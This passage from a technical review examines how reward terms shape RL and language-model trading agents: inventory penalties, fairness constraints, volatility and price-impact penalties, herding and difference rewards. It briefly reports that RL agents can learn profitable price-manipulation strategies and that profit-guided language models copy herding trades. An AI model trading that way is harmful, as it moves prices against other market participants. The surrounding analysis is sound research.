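An average over completed trades, like the per-trade penalty in the earlier example, leaves out people who don't trade because the spread is too wide. This omission would make little difference in the 2021 simulation, where each small trader places one order a day. In a real market, a designer would also need to track how many orders go unfilled and how many customers leave.

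The effective spread also understates the cost of a large order that a trader splits into many small ones. Each purchase may be priced close to the current midpoint while that midpoint rises. The usual measure for such an order is slippage, the difference between the average price paid and the midpoint when the order began.

Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, measured slippage to test whether a profit-seeking market maker would harm a trader working through a large order. They trained the agent in a simulated order book where trades move prices, and told it when a large order was in progress and whether the trader was buying or selling. The agent was free to profit by buying ahead of the other trader.

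The agent learned to profit from large purchases. Its Sharpe ratio rose from about 40 before the purchases to 150 during them. Yet the other trader's slippage was only 0.24 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 7.05 without the agent. For large sales, slippage fell from 10.36 to 2.31 basis points, but the agent's Sharpe ratio dropped below zero.

A market maker's profit is therefore a poor measure of its customers' costs. In this case both sides did better during large purchases, possibly because the agent's orders steadied the price. The result does not show that a cost term is unnecessary, because the comparison market had no learned market maker. An agent with a cost term might have reduced slippage further. The researchers tested 20 purchases and 20 sales, and the other trader followed a simple schedule. They suggested that an agent with a memory of past events and access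 to the time might learn to exploit that schedule.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Neither the 2001 nor the 2021 experiment appears to have a published replication. Most new market-making agents have no public-interest term in their reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) states that a market maker's objective should be profit, and rewards the change in the agent's wealth. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, train their agent to maximise trading revenue while controlling inventory. The reward in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) is the change in what the agent's holdings would sell for, minus a penalty for inventory.

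The closest successors apply public goals to other parts of a market. For example, *FairMarket-RL* (2025) uses a language model to score sellers' fairness in a small peer-to-peer market and adds the scores to their rewards. Vidler and Kaminka (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games*, wanted bond traders to increase total trading volume without coordinating. Each trader's reward is the market's total volume minus what the volume would have been without that trader. If a seller offers 60 bonds and a buyer wants 40, they trade 40. The trade would not happen without both of them, so each receives a reward of 40.

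Traders with this reward traded a higher total volume than those using any other method tested when the rules allowed such partial trades. When both sides had to name exactly the same quantity, about 70% of their attempts succeeded. The model has no prices, so it cannot show whether the extra trading was cheap or expensive.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, a work in progress, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the program that matches buyers with sellers. They rewarded it for market quality, including narrow spreads and the share of orders filled, and imposed fairness through a set of constraints. One constraint limits the gap between two groups of traders in the share of their orders they can expect to fill. The groups might differ in speed, order size or access to the market.

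In simulations based on Nasdaq data, the program without constraints achieved an effective spread of 0.85 basis points but broke the fairness limits at every check. With the constraints, the spread rose to 0.95 basis points, or from 85 to 95 cents on a $10,000 trade, and violations fell to 2.5% of checks. With an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the program took 145 training steps to recover after each violation. Cheng and colleagues cut this to 5 by tightening the limits in advance whenever violations began to build up.

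Fairness made trading slightly more expensive here, whereas in the 2021 experiment it came with narrower spreads. The difference probably comes from the starting points. A market maker trained mainly for profit keeps its spread wider than it needs to, so it can treat customers more equally and also charge them less. Cheng and colleagues' program was already designed to keep spreads narrow, and the fairness limits ruled out some of the cheapest ways to match orders.

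## Does making an agent cautious also make it good for the market?

Many market-making agents without a public-interest term in their reward still have a term that discourages risk. Designers add it to protect the firm from losses on its inventory. It might also help other traders, because a market maker with little inventory can more safely keep quoting when prices move, but it might hurt them if the agent avoids risk by trading less.

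### How an inventory penalty moves quotes

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use a common form of the reward:

reward = change in wealth − ζH² − ηH² (the last term only at the final step)

H is the agent's inventory, ζ is the weight on the running penalty and η is the weight on the terminal penalty, which encourages the agent to finish with no inventory. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* has a similar pair of penalties, with weights that differ between agents so that some are more cautious than others.

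Squaring the inventory penalizes shares owned and shares owed equally, which avoids the fault in Chan and Shelton's inventory term. Each extra share also adds more to the penalty than the last. Going from 10 shares to 11 raises H² by 21, while going from 10 to 9 lowers it by 19. The penalty therefore lowers the agent's reward for trades that add to the inventory and raises it for trades that reduce it.

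In the one-decision example, a flat charge per trade widened the best half-spread by the amount of the charge, and a bonus narrowed it. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, the best half-spreads are therefore

- when buying: 1/k + ζ(2H + 1)
- when selling: 1/k − ζ(2H − 1)

When k is 1.5, ζ is 0.01 and the agent holds 10 shares, customers selling to the agent pay a half-spread of 88 cents and those buying from it pay 48 cents. Without the penalty, both would pay 67 cents. The lower half-spread for buyers attracts so many extra orders that the average customer pays about 62 cents. A light penalty can therefore lower the average cost of trading, although sellers in this example pay more.

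The two half-spreads add up to 2/k + 2ζ, whatever the inventory. The penalty therefore widens the total spread by only 2 cents when ζ is 0.01, but by a dollar when ζ is 0.5. At 0.5, an agent with no inventory would receive fewer than half as many orders as it would without the penalty.

Some designers use a gentler penalty or a hard limit. Cheridito and Weiss penalise the absolute size of inventory instead of its square. In a simulated market where everyone else traded at random, the penalty cut the standard deviation of a small agent's profit by 66% and its average profit by 24%. When some of the other traders responded to imbalances in the order book, it cut the standard deviation by only about 30% and average profit by about 5%. Cheridito and Weiss suggest a penalty that adapts to market conditions.

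They also tested a rule that made the agent clear its whole inventory at the end of each session. Letting it keep a limited amount instead raised average profit by 4% to 11%. To clear its inventory, the agent had to accept other traders' quotes and pay the spread itself. A strict closing limit can therefore make a market maker compete with other traders for the available orders instead of supplying them.

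### Damping the gains from holding a position

Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach. They left the profit from the spread alone and reduced the reward for gains on inventory:

reward = spread profit + G − max(0, δG)

G is the inventory multiplied by the change in the midpoint, and δ is the damping factor. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 shares and δ is 0.6. If the price rises by 10 cents, the $100 gain counts as $40, but if it falls by 10 cents, the $100 loss counts in full. When both moves are equally likely, holding the shares lowers the agent's reward by $30 on average. With 2-cent moves, the average reduction is $6. Asymmetric damping therefore acts like an inventory penalty that rises with volatility.

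The researchers also tried a symmetric version, which would count the gain as $40 and the loss as −$40. Holding shares then carries no penalty on average, and the reward understates losses.

They tested the agents on replayed 2010 data for ten stocks, training on about 120 days and testing on 40 later days. Asymmetric damping at 0.6 cut the standard deviation of daily profit by at least 64% on every stock, compared with the same agent rewarded for plain profit. Average profit rose on five stocks and fell on five. Symmetric damping increased the standard deviation on nine of the ten. When the researchers varied the asymmetric factor for HSBC shares, the agent switched from large, one-sided inventories to small, balanced ones at a factor of around 0.1.

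Their final agent combined asymmetric damping with a better description of the market. It held an average of 104 HSBC shares, long or short, compared with 2,678 for a simple strategy that quoted at a fixed distance from the midpoint. The agent still lost money on two of the ten stocks.

Less speculation by the agent does little harm to other traders, but replayed data cannot show whether they were better off. Spooner and colleagues also did not measure what the agent's customers paid.

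*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties the inventory penalty to the firm's cash. The agent has an inventory threshold that rises with its cash, and the penalty is a share of the size of each reward, whether a gain or a loss. If the threshold is 50 shares and the agent has recently held 25 on average, the penalty is half the size of the reward, multiplied by a weight. The penalty reduces gains and increases losses, much as asymmetric damping does, but a richer firm can hold more stock for the same penalty.

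### How much caution is too much?

Wang and colleagues tested several levels of both quadratic penalties in the simulated market that supplied the numbers for the one-decision example. These are the results for agents that always quoted and that trained in a market with fixed settings:

| Penalty | Average return | Standard deviation of return | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 11.3 | 1.68 |
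| Running, ζ = 0.001 | 64.6 | 4.4 | 1.49 |
| Running, ζ = 0.01 | 53.1 | 3.9 | 1.89 |
| Terminal, η = 0.01 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 1.60 |
| Terminal, η = 0.1 | 59.9 | 4.7 | 1.49 |
| Terminal, η = 0.5 | 42.8 | 4.4 | 3.01 |
| Terminal, η = 1.0 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 2.30 |

The lightest penalties provided nearly all the protection. A terminal penalty of 0.01 cut the standard deviation from 11.3 to 4.1. Raising the penalty a hundredfold lowered the standard deviation only slightly further, to 3.9, but reduced the firm's average return by almost half.

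Customers also did badly under heavy penalties. For an agent that quoted steadily and symmetrically, the model's formula would give about 79 trades per session at a spread of 1.68, but only 29 at 3.01.

The terminal penalty did not affect the spread consistently, since the spread was narrower at a penalty of 1.0 than at 0.5. Steady, symmetric quotes with a spread of 2.30 would have earned about 57, nearly twice what the agent made. The agent's quotes were therefore probably lopsided or erratic, which makes the average spread a poor guide to the service it provided.

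Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a later experiment, another agent was supposed to reuse the quotes of the agent with a running penalty of 0.01, but could also choose not to quote. It quoted on both sides 99.9% of the time, yet it earned 64.7 with a spread of 1.43, compared with 53.1 and 1.89 in the table. The two results probably come from different training runs. If so, the narrower spreads under light penalties could also be due to chance, but the jump to 3.01 is much larger than this gap.

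An agent can also learn caution without a penalty. Following Spooner and Savani, Wang and colleagues trained a market maker against an opponent that changed the price trend and the flow of orders to make it lose money. In the fixed market, this agent's returns averaged 57.7 with a standard deviation of only 3.5, and its spread was 1.60.

Spooner and Savani's single-step analysis suggests why this kind of caution need not widen the spread. If the price is likely to fall, the best response is to lower both quotes by the same amount, which keeps them 2/k apart. The opponent does the most damage by making customers as sensitive to price as possible (k = 1.875), which reduces the best total spread from 1.33 to 1.07. The trained agent did not narrow its spread that far.

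### Why caution can narrow or widen the spread

Making a market maker more cautious can widen or narrow its spread, because it faces two risks that call for opposite responses. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) explains that narrower quotes make trades more regular, so the agent can rely on finding a buyer for what it has bought. Wider quotes leave it with less stock to lose money on if the price moves.

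*Optimal market making* (2016) separates these effects in an approximate formula for the best spread. One part of the formula shrinks as the market maker becomes more cautious, while the other grows with caution but exists only if the price is volatile. This second part doubles when volatility doubles, and halves when four times as many orders arrive. Caution is therefore most likely to widen spreads in volatile markets with few orders, where trading is already expensive. The formula measures caution differently from a quadratic penalty, so it does not predict the numbers in the table.

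Mani, Phelps and Parsons (2019), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Automated Market-Making*, found a case where caution narrowed spreads. They used a version of Chan and Shelton's market and gave every agent a reward that penalised inventory and wide spreads. They made some agents more cautious by changing how those agents learned, weighting better-than-expected results by 0.2 and worse-than-expected results by 1.8.

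All the cautious agents had narrower average spreads than the standard agent. Two of them earned much less, with profits in the low 30s compared with about 48 for the standard agent. A third, which used a different method to explore actions, earned slightly more than the standard agent.

Spreads may have been narrower because the spread penalty was certain while trading profits were not. An agent that discounts good surprises may give up some uncertain profit to avoid a certain penalty. If so, caution made the public-interest term more influential without changing its weight. Caution would not have this effect in a reward without that term.

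### Quoting all the time without trading much

Wang and colleagues also let their agents stop quoting. One type could quote on both sides or not at all, and it quoted nothing in at most 0.01% of steps. Another could also quote on one side only, but it still quoted on both sides in at least 96% of steps at every penalty level, more than exchanges typically require.

The simulation gave the agents little reason to stop quoting. Each trade was for one unit, and price volatility was fixed. The price typically moved by about 0.14 in a single step, while a trade at the unpenalised agent's average spread earned about 0.84. The agents also observed only the time and their own inventory, so they could not have recognised a dangerous market. The high quoting shares are therefore weak evidence of what such agents would do in a crisis.

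An agent can also have a high quoting share and still serve the market poorly. The agent with a terminal penalty of 0.5 always quoted on both sides of the market, but its spread was so wide that few people would have traded with it.

### When a penalty drives an agent out of the market

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether penalties encourage trading. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) simulated buyers and sellers who named random prices near the last price. One agent learned from profit alone, while the other was also penalised whenever its cash fell below a minimum or its inventory rose above a maximum. The researchers added this penalty to the loss, which the training algorithm minimises, and kept profit as the reward.

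The agent without the penalty earned exactly zero for long periods. Nand and Guney infer that it set its spread wide enough to discourage trade. The agent with the penalty earned more in total and usually quoted a tighter spread.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) argues that an inventory penalty has the opposite effect. Lejmi's agents traded five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin against replayed orders from Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events. The penalty is smallest when the agent holds nothing, and the easiest way to hold nothing is not to trade. When Lejmi removed the option of not quoting in a preliminary test, the agent moved to its widest quotes, where nobody traded with it.

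In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) trained market makers on a year of recorded orders for Amazon shares. Their agent usually chose not to trade, and a quadratic inventory penalty made it do so even more often. The penalty also improved the agent's financial results.

The studies differ in where the penalty starts and in whether quoting is profitable without it. Suppose an average trade earns 2 cents before any penalty, and the agent holds each share for ten steps. A penalty that starts with the first share and costs 0.1 cents per step takes 1 cent of the profit, so trading is still worthwhile. If informed traders reduce the average profit to half a cent, the same penalty turns it into a loss, and the agent does best to stop quoting. A penalty with a threshold, like Nand and Guney's, costs nothing on the first few shares, so the trade stays profitable. But if informed traders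 push the average profit below zero, the agent has a reason to stop quoting with or without a penalty.

The recorded markets resembled this last case. None of the market makers that Mohl and colleagues trained made a net profit, and none of Lejmi's had a positive average result in regular tests on new data. Not trading would have guaranteed a result of zero, which was better than anything the agents had learned to do. The agents therefore already had a reason not to trade, and the inventory penalty strengthened it.

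In Nand and Guney's market, no customer knew more than the agent, so a moderately wide quote should have made money on average. The agent that avoided trading had probably just failed to learn a profitable strategy. The penalty may have helped because an episode ended when the agent ran out of cash, so holding some in reserve let it keep trading. Nand and Guney report no repeated training runs, so part of the difference may be luck.

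Lejmi's main comparison does not isolate the penalty either, because both agents had it. The first was a retrained version of Mohl and colleagues' agent. The second had more information about the market, a wider choice of quotes, a tighter inventory limit and a rule that stopped it from taking new positions after large losses. The second agent's average loss was 9.6 ticks (the smallest price increments), compared with 46.1 for the first. It also quoted more often, choosing not to quote in 4.4% of steps compared with 19.2%, but it traded 43% less.

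A penalty meant to limit losses to informed traders had a similar effect. In another design, Lejmi used one agent to quote prices and a second to manage inventory. Penalizing the quoting agent when the price moved against it soon after a trade cut the average loss from 72.3 to 5.9 ticks. Trading volume also fell by 71%, and the share of steps without a quote rose from 1.6% to 20.4%. Lejmi trained each design only once.

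### When protecting the firm helps other traders

Caution probably helps other traders if quoting is already profitable and the penalty for holding stock is either light or applies only above a threshold. The agent then sells unwanted stock at lower prices, and it is less likely to run out of money and leave the market. A heavy penalty is more likely to hurt other traders, especially in a volatile market with few orders. A penalty that starts at the first share is also more likely to hurt them when informed traders have left little profit in quoting. In those conditions, the easiest way for the agent to protect the firm is to quote wide or not at all. None of the studies in this section measured customers' total costs, so this conclusion rests mainly on spreads and the amount of trading.

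An inventory penalty cannot distinguish between these two kinds of caution. It is zero both for an agent that bought 1,000 shares and resold them all and for an agent that never traded. Lejmi tried scaling the reward by trading volume, but this did not solve the problem.

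## Can a reward term make market prices more stable?

An inventory penalty steadies the firm's own results but does not measure what happens to market prices. Few designers have included price stability in the reward, although Aldridge and colleagues, in their survey of agentic AI in finance, urge researchers to build resilience into the reward.

### Four possible stability terms

A designer who wants calmer prices could penalise any of these quantities:

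| Penalty on | What it measures | What one agent can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of its own returns | Swings in the agent's wealth | Hold less |
| Its own price impact | Price changes due to its orders | Trade less or more slowly |
| Market-wide volatility | All price changes, including those due to news | Very little, unless it is large |
| Distance from fundamental value | The gap between the price and an estimate of the asset's worth | Buy below the estimate and sell above it, usually with little effect |

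The last two penalties conflict when there is news. Suppose bad news cuts a share's fundamental value, which is what its future income is worth today, from $100 to $90. If the price drops at once, the squared price changes add up to 100. If it falls by $1 a minute for ten minutes, they add up to only 10. A penalty on squared price changes therefore favours the slow fall, although people who buy on the way down pay too much. A penalty on distance from fundamental value favours the immediate drop.

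The fundamental-value penalty needs a good estimate of that value, because a mistaken one would push the price away from the true value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The gap between price and value shrank steadily as the models' share of the market grew. Their agreement helped when the information they shared was accurate, but in a real market nobody can check an estimate against the true value.

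### Penalising the agent's own volatility

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent could stay out of the market, invest half its money or invest all of it. Its basic reward was

reward = (exposure × next return − trading cost) / recent volatility − w × exposure

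where exposure is the share invested and the last term applies only during a crash. "Arbitrageurs" paid extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. "Herd-followers" earned a bonus for holding more after price rises and less after falls, and "manipulators" earned one for trading often.

An agent can most easily avoid volatile returns by holding nothing. With one of the two training algorithms, the arbitrageur ended up out of the market on two of the three currencies, which the researchers attributed to a strong volatility penalty. Some market makers had stopped quoting under inventory penalties for much the same reason.

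The crash term has a related weakness. An agent cannot end a crash, so it can reduce this penalty only by selling. If many agents had the same term, they would all have a reason to sell as prices fell, which could deepen the crash. The study could not test this because the agents trained separately and their trades did not move prices.

Its other results also describe strategies rather than markets. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. The arbitrageurs that kept trading had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns. Aldridge and colleagues report five training runs per configuration in one place and a single run in another, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

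### Penalising price impact

An agent rewarded only for profit may have a reason to move prices deliberately. Suppose an order for n shares permanently moves the price by √n cents and trades at the average of the prices before and after it. An agent that buys four shares one at a time pushes the price up by 4 cents and pays an average of 2 cents above the starting price. It then sells all four in one order, which lowers the price by only 2 cents, and receives 3 cents above the starting price for each share. The agent makes 1 cent per share and leaves the price 2 cents higher than it started.

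*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that agents can learn profitable strategies of this general kind without knowing the impact formula. Even a fairly small training set was enough, provided that volatility was not too high.

A penalty on price impact would discourage such trades, but it can have side effects. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that had to complete a large order and was penalized for its market impact. Because the penalty made most rewards negative and the agent received zero for each step after finishing, it had an incentive to finish early. The designers intended this, but faster trading usually increases price impact. A general impact penalty also discourages trades that move prices closer to fundamental value.

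Price impact is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the agent's orders. In *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), an agent facing a fixed impact formula learned a schedule very close to the mathematically best one. When the market makers learned too, the agent's impact depended on everyone's policies. A penalty based on a fixed estimate could therefore become inaccurate as other traders adapt.

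### Two markets with the same volatility

In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) put the three kinds of trader into a mathematical model where trades do move prices. The traders deal with an automated market maker, a formula that sets the price from the amounts of two assets in a pool. In this model, a purchase that adds 1% to the pool's cash raises the price by about 2%.

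The first step is to show how the herd-follower's reward produces herding. After a price rise the bonus is κ × (exposure − ½), and after a fall it has the opposite sign. A half-invested agent that looks only one step ahead will always follow the last move if

κ > (size of expected return + trading cost) / recent volatility + w

With an expected return of 0.2%, a cost of 0.1%, volatility of 1% and w at 0.5, any κ above 0.8 makes the agent buy after every rise and sell after every fall, even when it expects to lose money.

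The return in each period is

return = β × (direction of the last return) + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. News is random, independent from one period to the next, and equally likely to be good or bad. The feedback β equals λ(h − α), where h is the number of herd-followers, α is the number of traders who oppose the last move, and λ is the price impact of one trader. Aldridge describes a market full of opposing traders as dominated by arbitrage, but at this stage the model assumes that these traders exist and does not derive their behaviour from the arbitrageur's reward.

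Now compare a market that has only herd-followers with one that has the same number of opposing traders. If β is 1 in the first, it is −1 in the second:

| Market | Return after a rise | Return after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | News + 1 | News − 1 |
| Opposing trades | News − 1 | News + 1 |

Rises and falls are equally common in both markets because the news is symmetric. In each market, half of all returns are therefore news plus 1 and half are news minus 1. The two markets have the same volatility, frequency of large losses and trading volume.

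The difference is in the order of the returns. Suppose news follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the feedback also has size s. Under herding, 84% of falls are followed by another fall, so the average run of falls lasts 1/(1 − 0.84), or 6.3 periods. Under opposing trades, only 16% of falls are followed by another, and the average run lasts 1.19 periods. These figures count every fall as stress. If only falls larger than s count, the same formula gives an average episode of 2 periods under herding and 1.02 under opposing trades.

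A penalty on market volatility would give both markets the same score, but it might still help in a market with herding. With s at 1, the variance of returns is β² + 1. If the first market gains one opposing trader for every two herd-followers, β drops from 1 to 0.5, the variance drops from 2 to 1.25, and the average run of falling prices shortens from 6.3 to 3.2 periods. But once the two groups balance, the penalty discourages further opposing trades, even though they would shorten the runs further.

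### What serial correlation reveals

Serial correlation measures whether a return tends to have the same sign as the one before. In the example with feedback equal to s, it is about +0.58 under herding and −0.58 under opposing trades. Volatility over longer intervals is also higher under herding, where successive moves add up, than under opposing trades, where they partly cancel. A designer could therefore penalise positive serial correlation or measure volatility over longer intervals.

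Such a measure takes time to become reliable. Aldridge's simplest test counts how often two successive returns have the same sign, and diagnoses herding if they do more than half the time. If the feedback equals s, 27 returns are enough to limit the chance of error to 5%, but if it is a tenth of s, the same guarantee takes about 2,700. Any test would need at least about 80 returns in that weaker case. A reward based on this measure would arrive long after the trades that affected it.

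The agent's own losses are not a substitute for a measure of price stability. A herd-follower cuts its exposure by half its money after each fall, so its spells of heavy losses can last at most two periods. This explains why herd-followers had short losses in the companion study. A penalty on long spells of loss would therefore not penalize them, even though in the model their selling prolongs falls for everyone else.

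The cryptocurrency data do not show the model's mechanism. Over the full sample, hourly returns had no statistically significant feedback in either direction. Runs of hours with falls of more than 2% averaged about 1.1 hours, longer than the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if such hours were independent. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent hours to follow one another, which the model leaves out.

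### Why profit-seekers join the herd

Aldridge next added traders who could join the herd, oppose it or stay out. Each position lasts one period and costs a fee. A trader's purchase raises the price and its later sale lowers it again, so on average it gains nothing from its own impact. Its profit comes from the herd. A trader who follows the last move gains λh from the herd's orders if the price keeps going in the same direction, and nothing from them if it reverses. With q as the probability that the direction persists, the average profits are

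- for joining the herd: λhq − fee
- for opposing it: −λhq − fee

Opposing the herd therefore always loses money, while joining it can be profitable if enough others join too. Suppose λ and s are 1, h is 0.3 and the fee is 0.2. If no profit-seekers join, the direction persists 62% of the time, and a trader who joined would earn 0.185 before the fee, which is less than the fee. If they all join, their trades raise the probability of persistence, q, to 72% and the profit before the fee to 0.216, which exceeds the fee.

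Whether the simulated learners ended up joining the herd depended on how many joined at the start. When 15% began by joining, fewer than 1% were in the herd at the end, compared with 98% when 40% began by joining. If all the learners join, the average run of price falls lasts 3.59 periods, up from 2.62 with the herd alone. A higher fee would have kept the profit-seekers out, but no fee could have made opposing the herd profitable.

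Language models may also respond to profit in this way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test first used on financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But when explicitly guided to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when it was profitable.

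### Market makers can steady prices and then leave

Traders can afford to oppose the herd if someone else pays them to do it. The market makers in Aldridge's model absorb some of the herd's orders, hold the stock for one period and earn a fixed spread, so their average profit per unit is the spread minus λhq. In the example, with no profit-seekers trading with the herd, the market makers shorten the average run of falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00, the same as for coin tosses. They weaken trends that are just beginning, but not those already under way.

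This protection can disappear suddenly. As more money follows the herd, price moves last longer and market makers lose more on the stock they hold. Once the loss exceeds the spread, some leave. Price moves then last even longer, so the others lose money and leave too. With a spread of 0.2 and a trading fee of 0.12, the market makers leave when the capital of the profit-seekers who follow the herd exceeds 0.51, and the average run of falls jumps from 3.00 to 3.37 periods. They do not return until that capital falls below 0.21.

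An exchange could delay market makers' exit by paying them a rebate. By Aldridge's formula, raising their income from 0.20 to 0.21 per unit would move the exit point from 0.51 to about 0.77 and the return point from 0.21 to about 0.47. A high enough fee on other traders would drive out the profit-seekers who join the herd. A designer could instead add a bonus to the market maker's reward. This would affect a learned agent's choices in the same way as an equal rebate, but the firm would bear the cost.

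These results depend on strong assumptions. Herd-followers react only to the direction of the last move, profit-seekers hold every position for one period, and no single trader is large enough to affect the outcome. The asset also has no outside price. If it traded elsewhere, a trader could profit by opposing a herd that had pushed the pool's price away from the outside price. Aldridge's simulations closely matched the formulas, but they used the same assumptions.

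### Giving one agent credit for a shared result

Suppose a designer puts market-wide volatility into the reward of every agent in a market of 200. If each agent buys or sells one unit at random, a single agent shifts net demand by one unit, while the other 199 together typically shift it by about 14. If one agent learns to trade more responsibly, the effect on its own reward will therefore be hard to detect among the effects of the others' trades.

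*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* treats this as a signal-to-noise problem. The signal is how sensitive the reward is to the agent's own action, and the noise is how sensitive it is to other agents' actions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* adds that a shared reward often requires central communication, because somebody has to tell every agent the overall result.

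The difference reward removes much of the noise. It is

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except agent i)

where G is the result for the whole market. Suppose price changes are proportional to net purchases, and G is minus the square of net purchases. If the others buy a net 10 units and the agent sells 1, G is −81. Without the agent it would have been −100, so the agent's reward is +19. Had it bought 1 unit, G would have been −121 and its reward −21. More generally, if the others' net purchases are N and the agent's are a,

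D = −(N + a)² + N² = −2Na − a²

A modest trade against the crowd earns a positive reward, while any trade with the crowd earns a negative one.

The result without the agent does not depend on what the agent does, so changing from buying to selling raises both the difference reward and the market's result by 40. An agent that increases its own reward therefore cannot make the shared result worse. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls this type of reward the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed.

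The difference reward would encourage traders to oppose the herd, which profit alone discourages in Aldridge's model. The first trader to do so loses 0.385 per unit, made up of 0.185 from price changes and 0.2 in fees. The reward would need enough weight to outweigh that loss, and the trader's firm would still bear the loss.

The unobserved market has to be simulated or inferred from an estimate of price impact. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that the group's observed rewards are not enough to work out each agent's contribution. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random. One system uses the first agent's choice as the group reward, and another uses the second's. The rewards look identical in both systems, even though the first agent's choice determines the reward in only one of them.

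Difference rewards can also undervalue backup capacity. In the simplest case in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), an agent receives credit only for what it alone secures. If either of two market makers could absorb the whole order flow, removing one changes nothing, so both receive zero credit. A second market maker might be valuable in a crisis, but this reward would not reflect that unless training included crises.

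### A test with trading volume instead of prices

Vidler and Kaminka ran 1,300 bond-trading agents for 10,000 rounds, and the agents learned to increase total volume. In each round the program gave small traders up to 10 bonds to trade and large traders up to 40, then paired them at random. Each agent chose how much to offer and updated a table of expected rewards. The game has no prices, so it cannot show whether difference rewards reduce volatility.

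When the rules allowed partial trades, each agent's difference reward was the number of bonds it traded. A selfish agent designed to trade as much as possible would have had the same reward, and its best strategy would have been to offer everything.

The experiment included a "greedy" agent that always did this, and no other strategy can produce more trade. It still scored lower, because the scoring deducted 20% of any amount it offered beyond its partner's offer. If a greedy agent offered 30 bonds and its partner offered 10, they traded 10, but the greedy agent's recorded volume was only 6. The apparent advantage of difference rewards over greedy trading therefore depends on this deduction.

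Agents that shared a reward based on the whole market's volume traded less than those with difference rewards, as expected given the credit problem. When both sides had to name the same quantity, difference rewards worked about as well as a local reward that penalised oversized offers.

### Penalties for illiquidity and mispricing

Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, put two market-wide terms into the rewards of 200 simulated traders. The traders used an order book and shared one neural network, but they differed in risk aversion, patience and access to information. Apart from penalties for running out of cash or selling shares they did not own, the reward was

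reward = utility − 0.005 × illiquidity − 0.20 × mispricing

Utility rises with wealth, falls with risk and always lies between −1 and 1. Illiquidity is

1/B + 1/S + (larger of B and S / smaller of B and S − 1)

where B and S are the volumes of buy and sell orders near the midpoint, with closer orders counting for more. If both are 50, illiquidity is 0.04. If B rises to 100, illiquidity jumps to 1.03, although the book now holds more orders. Unless the book is nearly empty, the term mainly measures imbalance.

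The mispricing term grows the longer the price stays on the same side of fundamental value. A constant gap of 2% counts as about 0.02 after one step and 0.06 after ten. With a weight of 0.20, the term lowers the reward by about 0.012 after ten steps.

Simulated prices generally followed fundamental value, and several of their statistical features resembled those of Japanese shares. However, Hashimoto and colleagues never trained the traders without the two terms, so the results cannot show whether the terms made prices more stable. An earlier version of the study, *Emergence from Emergence* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2025), did not include this comparison either.

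Each trader also saw an estimate of fundamental value and could profit by buying below it and selling above it, which gave the traders another reason to keep prices near that value. Volatility can fall even when the reward has no term for it, as it did in the 2021 fairness experiment. A direct test would be to set each reward weight to zero, retrain the traders several times, and compare volatility, serial correlation and the depth of the order book.

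The researchers removed differences between traders instead. Giving everyone the same risk aversion lowered the traders' total utility from 1,017 to 847, and giving everyone the same patience lowered it to 862. Giving everyone equal access to information barely changed it. With all three differences removed, simulated prices matched the Japanese data less closely, even though the reward still contained both penalties. The mix of traders therefore affected prices too, so a penalty that works with one mix might not work with another.

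Patient traders, those with high discount factors, tended to supply liquidity by posting orders at prices that favoured them and waiting, while impatient traders accepted worse prices to trade immediately. A designer might therefore affect the depth of the order book by adjusting the discount factor, without adding a reward term for depth.

### Changing the instructions of language models

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) varied the intervention in both directions. Its simulated markets each had 20 or 24 agents, and the study used 14 language models. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. A fixed payment per share at the end kept the fundamental value constant at 0.7/0.05, or 14, so the researchers could measure a bubble exactly.

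The agents were instructed to maximise their own earnings. Like many human investors, they expected recent price trends to continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained value while keeping those that had lost it. When Ouyang and Sui added instructions that suppressed particular biases, bubbles became significantly smaller, while instructions that strengthened the biases made bubbles larger.

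This is better evidence of cause and effect than a simulation in which the stability terms never change. But the instructions corrected how agents reasoned about their own trades, without directing them to give up profit for stable prices. Unlike real traders, the agents also had enough information to calculate the share's true value.

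## Should a legal duty be a reward term, a hard limit or a paid service?

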